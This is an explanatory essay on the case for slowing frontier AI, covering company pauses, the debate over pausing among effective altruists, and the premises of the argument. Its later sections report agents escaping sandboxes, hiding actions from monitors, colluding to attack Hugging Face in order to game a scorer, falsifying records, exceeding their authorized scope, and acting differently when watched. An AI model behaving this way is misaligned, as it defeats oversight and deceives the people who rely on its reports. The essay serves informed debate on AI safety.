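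Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but they are part of Carlsmith's brakes because a company is more likely to hold back if someone it trusts can confirm that its rivals are doing the same. The parts of the plan that would directly slow AI depended on other companies and on governments, so as of September Anthropic had not yet promised to slow down.

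Even the promise about evaluators has been hard to keep in full. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei had been asking for stronger regulation before he asked for a slower pace. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay put testing into a broader outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five principles:

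1. Risk assessments: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally. It also discloses serious incidents and shares sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and it can also block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. It has to follow a defined procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions.
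3. Embedded evaluators: the access that Anthropic offered voluntarily in September becomes compulsory for every frontier company.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement: a company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement.
5. Pacing the frontier: the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

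A regulator that can block internal training and use has much more power than one that can only stop sales, because its authority covers models that a company keeps for its own researchers. This is a form of green-lighting, since officials would have to judge whether a model is safe enough to go ahead.

Amodei wants these principles to be a minimum. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the assessments and tests would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate scaling policy. He wants Amodei to explain how a regulator could tell a serious risk report from one written only to satisfy the law.

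The length of the wait in the fourth principle matters a great deal. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company finishes a new model every 120 days and needs each one to build the next.

| Wait before using the new model for research | Time between models | Reduction in the rate of new models |
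|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | None |
| 14 days | 134 days | 10% |
| 60 days | 180 days | 33% |
| 90 days | 210 days | 43% |

These reductions are upper limits, because the company's staff and older models can keep working during the wait. Anthropic's wait is broader in one way, since it applies after each model is trained and not only after a big jump in capability. But it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei thinks the law should impose on everyone, and it probably slows Anthropic very little.

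Anthropic has also made a larger sacrifice by delaying the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic has therefore paused a specified activity for a roughly stated period. This is consistent with Amodei's rejection of pausing, which applies to AI development as a whole. He cites the risk that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every country. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so Amodei's answer would show how much his position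 depends on the other two reasons.

### OpenAI's moving limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different plan, in which developers would agree on limits to how capable their models may become. They would commit to staying within a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should begin.

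Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it became far more intelligent than people. They would therefore cap how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and raise the cap as safety techniques and people's own capabilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

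This is a conditional commitment for now, because no one has to stop until a model approaches a limit that the companies haven't yet chosen. It is also green-lighting, but Altman and Brockman haven't named anyone to give the approval. As Diario TI notes, the main difference from Amodei's plan is who decides. Amodei wants a law backed by a regulator, while Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement between labs and don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement.

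Pachocki suggests perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI publishes its logarithm, and lower scores mean better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began solving open mathematics problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37 percent, and a score of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

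Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses in the measure. Developers test on different data, and OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer before it answers, without any improvement in its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would leave companies free to improve AI this way, which is partly why Pachocki wants other measurements as well. Amodei still welcomed the proposal as a step toward a common measure of capability, which his own plan for pacing the industry would need.

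### The pause that never happened in 2023

No major lab announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter. That May, Google said it was training Gemini, and it later claimed that the largest version outperformed GPT-4. A year after the letter, the institute complained that companies had instead invested vast sums in infrastructure for training larger models.

OpenAI nevertheless did part of what the signatories wanted. Altman said in April 2023 that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, though he didn't present this as a concession to them. No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 before the six months ended, but companies were preparing the next generation. Gaps between releases are normal, so a few months without a better model are poor evidence that anyone has slowed down.

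### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic committed in its original scaling policy to pause if a model needed safeguards that the company didn't have. It isn't known to have stopped training a model for this reason.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revision had no immediate effect on frontier development, but it changed what outsiders could expect in a close race, when a company would lose the most by pausing and a binding promise would matter most.

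Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. This commitment is also conditional, but it is much weaker than the old pledge because it depends on what Anthropic believes, not on a test result. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would recognise when it had reached that point.

### The company pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026.

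| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Over |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear whether everything has resumed |
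| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Still in force |

OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI also moved resources into safety as part of the pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to the escape of an unreleased model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. The pause may have delayed later models, but it didn't keep a much more capable model from reaching customers that month.

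OpenAI's September halt came after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The halt was closer to a moratorium, though it was widely called a pause, because OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its safeguards. The company used teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October. Its account of the restart doesn't mention pretraining, which may have continued throughout.

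Those 11 days made OpenAI safer in at least one respect, since it found and repaired escape routes. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood still hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training restarted.

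When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it held back only a release. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). About seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says this model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). It is also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). Shelving the earlier model may well have protected users from one that exceeded its instructions, but it didn't stop OpenAI from building a more capable one.

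There is little sign that any of this slowed the frontier. 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's figures, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.76 on the perplexity scale and an unreleased model at 0.73. OpenAI's best score improved by less than 0.10 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the end of 2025, then by more than 0.16 in 2026 alone. Pachocki attributes the faster progress mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

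These scores cover the whole year at one company, so they can't show what happened in the weeks around each pause. OpenAI might have progressed even faster without the interruptions. It says the September halt had a "real competitive cost". That is plausible even if the frontier as a whole didn't slow, because rivals could keep working while OpenAI's models were idle.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses and applies to an earlier stage of development, so it is more likely to set back a whole generation of the company's models. It is too early to measure the effect. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Amodei wants other companies to follow. If they don't, delaying Anthropic's next model may not delay the best model in the world.

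## How effective altruists have disagreed about slowing

People in effective altruism (EA) have never agreed on whether to slow AI down. Until about 2023, many of those who worried about AI barely considered slowing it, and some went to work for the companies building it. When people in the movement later debated a pause in public, several contributors argued against one.

### Inside the companies or outside them

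One strategy is to work in or alongside the leading companies. Its supporters expect someone to build powerful AI whatever they do, and would rather have careful people involved. Safety researchers inside a company can also study its newest models. If one company adopts a good safety rule, its rivals may copy it to meet employees' and governments' expectations, and so start to compete on safety. Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board was an early attempt at this strategy.

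If these supporters are right, companies with many safety-minded staff should make sacrifices that other companies avoid, and the others should gradually follow. The strategy fails if the companies drop their commitments once keeping them becomes burdensome, or if the staff do more to speed AI up than to make it safe.

The other strategy is to press for a halt from outside the companies. Its supporters think competition is too strong for any company to stop alone, whoever works there, so governments have to restrict all of them at once. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, also thinks that taking a job at an AI company confuses the public, because most people don't expect someone who considers a technology dangerous to help build it.

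Elmore came from animal advocacy, where working with companies and campaigning against them often help each other. The Good Food Institute welcomed the meat company Tyson's investment in cultivated meat while another charity, the Humane League, was campaigning against Tyson. Campaigners for a pause expect public pressure to produce binding rules, or at least to make milder proposals look moderate. Their strategy would fail if governments did nothing, if a badly designed pause restrained only the careful companies, or if AI became so partisan that one side rejected any restriction.

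### Grace's case for considering it

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the movement's reluctance to slow AI. She found it odd that people who would spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence were so quick to dismiss slowing AI as too ambitious. The reasons they gave her included the risk of losing a race to China or to reckless companies, the difficulty of coordinating the whole world, and the risk of alienating friends who worked on AI. She suspected some also hated to side with Luddites, or hoped AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives.

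She answered that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also avoided human cloning without much explicit coordination. To the objection that slowing AI would betray friends in the field, she replied that the typical machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, so many of them might welcome more caution. Her examples are weaker evidence that countries would hold back a technology they were racing to build, because no government feared that a strep vaccine would give a rival dominance.

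Grace analyzed races separately with a simple game. Two developers each decide whether to spend one unit to build powerful AI. If only one builds, it takes ten units from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both lose ten. If neither builds, nothing changes. The table shows one developer's expected result.

| Chance that building ends in disaster | Builds alone | Both build | Holds back while the rival builds | Best choice |
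|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Never build |

With these numbers, building alone is worthwhile only if the risk is below 45 percent, but a developer whose rival is already building should join in at any risk below 90 percent. Grace stressed that the numbers were invented and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units, building alone would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 8 percent. The 90 percent figure wouldn't change, because one developer's restraint doesn't prevent the disaster if the rival goes ahead. So people who agree that the danger is large can still disagree about racing if they disagree about whether the rival would stop.

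Racing can be a mistake even when the rival won't stop. In another of Grace's models, half the benefit of one side's safety work also goes to the other side. She assumed that unaligned AI had a 7 percent chance of causing doom and that the rival was spending nothing on safety. The best choice was still to spend everything on safety and let the rival win. She thought these models weren't very good, but were better than the intuitions people were using to justify a race.

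Grace was sceptical of the inside strategy too. She argued that if a superhuman AI won't share human values, the good intentions of the people who switch it on matter very little, though she would still "pay a lot to be in the room to try". She tentatively guessed that some efforts to slow AI were a good idea, and mainly wanted people to think about it. Slowing became a more common goal around the time her essay appeared, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT three weeks earlier probably changed more minds than any essay.

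### The 2023 pause debate

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the movement's online forum about an AI pause. The writer Scott Alexander sorted the contributors' opinions into five positions in *Pause For Thought* (2023).

| Position | Supporters in the debate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause of about six months | None | Chips keep improving, so AI could jump ahead when the pause ends |
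| Surgical pause, just before AI becomes dangerous | An anonymous researcher at an AI company | Nobody may recognise the right moment |
| Pause until a regulator is ready | David Manheim, Thomas Larsen | An AI system might deceive the regulator |
| Total stop | Rob Bensinger | People may eventually be able to train dangerous AI on a laptop |
| No pause | Nora Belrose | It gives up extra time for safety research |

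The first row is surprising because many participants had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. Alexander explains that they signed it to support something else, usually a longer or better-timed halt. Elmore, who wanted an indefinite global pause, cited an August 2023 poll in which 58 percent of Americans supported a six-month one. The public was therefore more supportive of a six-month pause than the debaters were, probably because the debaters had thought harder about what would happen after it ended.

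Supporters of a surgical pause hoped to use a safe lead when pausing would be most valuable. If the West were about to create dangerous AI and China were two years behind, Western companies could pause for almost two years, study their advanced models in that time, and still finish first. Elmore replied that nobody knows where the last safe point is, and that building support for a pause takes too long for anyone to time it so precisely.

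Elmore and the anonymous researcher also disagreed about campaigning. The researcher believed that the best alignment work happened inside the AI companies, and that public pressure would push them into work that looked good instead of work that reduced risk. Elmore thought that if safety advocates stayed quiet, the companies would control what the public heard.

The longest argument was in the comments under Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She expected a partial pause to send the least careful researchers to countries that hadn't joined. She also opposed a successful global pause, because she put the chance that enforcing it would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40 percent and the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 percent. Someone who put the risk from AI at 50 percent, or the risk of tyranny at 1 percent, would reach the opposite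 conclusion.

Manheim thought the tyranny estimate was far too high, since treaties to limit nuclear weapons had done some good without producing a world dictatorship. Another commenter, Gerald Monroe, offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful, profitable or military technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. Manheim later wrote that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. He also came to agree with Belrose that most of the disagreement was over predictions, not values.

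Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. But he thought that without AI there was at least a 50 percent chance of human extinction or severe decline within a century, so he favoured only short, well-designed pauses.

### Karnofsky's preference for conditions

Karnofsky published *We're not ready* (2023) a few weeks after the debate, while he was still at Open Philanthropy. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately pause work on more capable models, the chips to train them and better methods, and that the pause might have to last for decades. He estimated a 10 to 90 percent chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world if developers built it soon and in roughly the current way.

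He was much less sure about the pauses that campaigners might realistically get. He thought an American law against training runs larger than the current ones would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without an international agreement. But he thought a presidential order that the next president was likely to cancel would be bad, because companies might then race ahead faster than before.

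Karnofsky put his effort into company scaling policies instead. People who thought the danger was distant or small could support a conditional promise to pause, so he expected it to attract a much larger coalition than an immediate pause would. He acknowledged that governments might treat these policies as a substitute for regulation, which he thought would also be necessary. He disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

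A person can therefore want the whole world to stop and still decline to campaign for it. Karnofsky can accurately be called a supporter of slowing, but readers would learn little from that about how he spent his time.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which belongs more to the rationalist community than to effective altruism, moved furthest toward the outside strategy. Its founders originally wanted to speed up smarter-than-human AI because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and the institute spent most of the next two decades working on alignment or recruiting others to work on it.

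As late as 2022, Yudkowsky thought that persuading the most careful companies to stop would achieve little, because a less careful one would build the same thing a year or so later. In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its priority. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to staff becoming more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time. They were more hopeful partly because the public's response to Yudkowsky's interviews and articles had surprised them.

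The institute's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) that the new objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier objection, since a worldwide halt would also stop the less careful companies. Not all of the institute's staff agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart thought research was still what the institute did best, and that influencing company leaders would achieve more over the next few years than hoping for substantial regulation.

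### Who pays for pause campaigns

Coefficient Giving's position on slowing AI has been unclear. When it was called Open Philanthropy, some people complained that it didn't seem to fund several of the main groups campaigning about AI, including PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. A staff member, speaking personally, agreed that it had published less about its thinking than would be ideal.

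Another staff member, who worked on AI policy, wanted people who think superintelligence would kill everyone to argue it "loudly and repeatedly". This person saw lack of political will as the biggest obstacle, but also thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. Open Philanthropy did support people who publicly criticised the AI companies, though criticising a company is different from campaigning to halt its work. A colleague compiled a list of these critics to prove the support existed, but it at first included two journalists Open Philanthropy had never funded.

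Pause campaigns started with very little money. In September 2023 Elmore was raising funds for little more than her own salary. MIRI, by contrast, had just over two years of reserves at the end of 2024, so it dropped its plan for a formal fundraiser. One writer on the movement's forum estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio was backwards. If slowing AI had been the movement's main programme, its biggest donors would probably have paid for more advocates.

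Some campaigns have reached politicians despite small budgets. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum, credits a three-person team at ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures, a much weaker commitment than backing a halt.

It is unclear how many effective altruists support a pause. In one online discussion, where neither side had survey data, a participant guessed that most would oppose a pause because they thought it would increase overall risk, but that they would also object to companies racing. Someone on the other side replied that effective altruists see themselves as a technocratic elite and don't want to organise ordinary people. EA Forum voters gave Elmore's case for public campaigning 263 points, according to the forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, so it was hardly a fringe view, but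 people often vote for a well-argued post without agreeing with it.

### How both strategies had fared by 2026

Rival companies copied Anthropic's scaling policy, as supporters of the inside strategy had hoped. But by the supporters' own standard, Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause counts as a serious failure. Anthropic's later training delay is evidence in their favour, but it is only one case, and the company could reverse it at any time.

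Campaigners haven't persuaded any major government to halt AI development either. The heads of the leading companies now talk about slowing down, but OpenAI's agents had just hacked another company, so the campaigners can't be confident that they deserve much of the credit. In 2023, Elmore worried that Donald Trump might adopt the slogan "Pause AI" and make his opponents reject it. Trump instead called the danger a hoax, though members of both parties still sponsor frontier AI bills.

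Public campaigns also attract people the organisers can't control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a man linked to an attack in 2026 had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. AI safety insiders also condemned the attack, but some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated it.

By autumn 2026 the careers charity 80,000 Hours was urging open pressure on AI companies. It didn't tell everyone to follow Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. In October Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours advised staff at AI companies to ask whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement or keep it from going badly, and to move immediately if it wasn't. In November he called being "a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies" a real job.

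The words "or in" leave room for people who stay and object, but staying has risks. Wiblin wrote in October that OpenAI had just fired three people who were trying to ensure its models could still be monitored. Some people still think they can do more from inside. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, as does Joe Carlsmith, who has argued publicly for restraining AI. Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, two months before 80,000 Hours published his lectures on the danger.

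## The argument for slowing, premise by premise

People who want to slow frontier AI don't all give the same reasons, but most versions of the case need something like these four premises:

1. Continued development at the present rate carries a substantial chance of catastrophe.
2. AI's capabilities are outrunning the means of controlling it.
3. Safety work needs calendar time, and people would use extra time well.
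4. Waiting for proof of danger would leave too little time to act.

A person can accept some of these premises and reject others. Which ones they accept determines whether they should want governments and companies to prepare to slow frontier AI development, slow it now, or halt it.

### Premise 1: the present course carries a substantial chance of catastrophe

Paul Christiano began his Hinton Lectures, given over three nights in Toronto in November 2026, by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

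His most quoted estimate, recorded by Christiano and Wiblin, is that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to go more slowly and hopes the real risk is much lower, so the coin flip isn't his forecast of what will happen. He said only that the risk on the course he expects remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He also told the audience that no quantitative model can produce such a number, that there is no set of similar past events to count, and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

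He has also given figures for shorter periods. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. A constant 4 percent a year would add up to only about 11.5 percent over three years, so he must have expected the second and third years to be more dangerous, at about 6 percent each. Two months later he told Dwarkesh Patel that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

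Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His alarm is therefore better evidence than the same alarm from a lifelong pessimist, but it is still one man's judgement, and that judgement changed a lot in two months.

Other people's estimates vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years.

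| Who | What might happen | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover if developers take the fastest path | Not stated | About 50% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Hinton | AI ends humanity | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | A century | About 10% |
| Typical machine learning researcher, in surveys that Katja Grace cited in 2022 | AI destroys humanity | Not stated | 5–10% |
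| Nora Belrose, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment | Not stated | 1–2% |
| Yann LeCun | AI catastrophe | Not stated | Effectively zero |

These numbers are hard to compare because they concern different events and cover different periods. A 20 percent chance over 30 years averages about 0.7 percent a year, less than a fifth of the figure Christiano gave in September for a single year. The surveys show that people outside the AI safety field are worried too. But machine learning researchers have no special training in forecasting disasters, and nobody has a record of getting this kind of forecast right.

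The sceptics' best arguments concern the steps that lead to a takeover. Grace has collected many of them, although she still worries about AI and favours slowing it. Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* lists several. Very capable systems might not pursue goals strongly. If they do, the goals might not be bad, because current training methods seem fairly good at teaching a system what people really want. A badly motivated system might also not be much more powerful than people with their own AI tools.

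Such doubts lower the estimate quickly, because every step has to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that advanced systems pursue goals strongly, a 40 percent chance that those goals are then bad, and a 50 percent chance that the systems can then overpower everyone. The chance of all three is 10 percent. A sceptic who gives each step 10 percent gets 0.1 percent.

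A sceptic who puts the risk at "effectively zero", though, has to be nearly certain that at least one step won't happen, which is a strong claim about machines nobody has built yet. Christiano admits that no model yields a number, and that is as good a reason to distrust LeCun's zero as to distrust Christiano's own coin flip. A catastrophe also needn't mean extinction. Dario Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) likewise argues for a slowdown without relying on extinction.

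The first premise is therefore reasonable if "substantial" means a few percent or more. The evidence doesn't support an estimate as precise as 15 percent, let alone establish 50 percent.

### Premise 2: capabilities are outrunning the means of control

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the most important evidence for this premise. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and applied fewer safeguards than it does to its public products.

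OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

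The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported instead that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to disqualify any answer they hadn't obtained properly. The scorer didn't check how they got their answers, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

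The agents' cooperation surprised the investigators more than their cheating did. Agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their assignment but joined the attack anyway, often to help the others. Of 533 agents already in contact with the group before the attack, more than 90 percent joined. Some accepted failing their own task in order to get information for the rest. At least one refused, and a LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted the agent's name published so that people could honour it.

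OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains the most direct evidence about control. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a message for others on 12 May, during training. An internal team saw some of this activity later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done after an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI also found that complicated cheating had become more common during one training run, and that the training had reinforced it.

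### What the Hugging Face incident doesn't show

The agents didn't try to take over OpenAI or the world, and there is little sign that they meant to hurt anyone. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Agents did experiment with falsifying records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contain small falsified tests. But they were trying to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the investigation, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

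The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, though the investigators noted no removals important to their conclusions beyond those marked in the text. Their agreement didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5 percent of the attackers were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

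People have drawn very different lessons from the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), writing that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Christiano thinks it unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested more simply that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task.

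The commenter's explanation fits the evidence at least as well as Cotra's, but it isn't very comforting, because hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, and OpenAI hadn't told any of them to do it. Cotra's "50%" isn't based on any defined scale, so an ambition to take over might be a small step from what the agents did or a large one. Zvi Mowshowitz shares much of Christiano's alarm, but he lists several ways such an episode could end without a takeover. The AI might get its reward and stop trying to control anything else, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it.

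### Was it just one company's carelessness?

Critics can accept all the investigators' findings and still object that OpenAI simply had bad security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. If this is right, the remedy is to fix the security, and slowing the whole industry would be an odd response to one company's mistakes.

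Amodei answers that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't expect better security alone to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Companies can contain a badly behaved agent more securely, but they also want to sell agents that work on customers' computers with internet access.

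The objection still has some force. OpenAI repaired several escape routes during its September halt, so some of the gap can close in days. One incident, however bad, also can't show a trend. Better evidence of a trend would be that the usual ways of checking a model are becoming less reliable.

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes researchers' tests of OpenAI's Astra model. About half the time, the model detected that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret, since it might behave differently outside tests. When researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez works for 80,000 Hours, which campaigns on this issue, but the problem she describes is more worrying than a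 security lapse because a company can't fix it with a step as simple as disconnecting a cable.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The gap between capabilities and control could widen quickly if AI systems start doing most of the work of improving AI. Christiano thinks this has begun. He told Patel that the data were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months. He said in Toronto that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and reached a similar conclusion, but couldn't publish the results.

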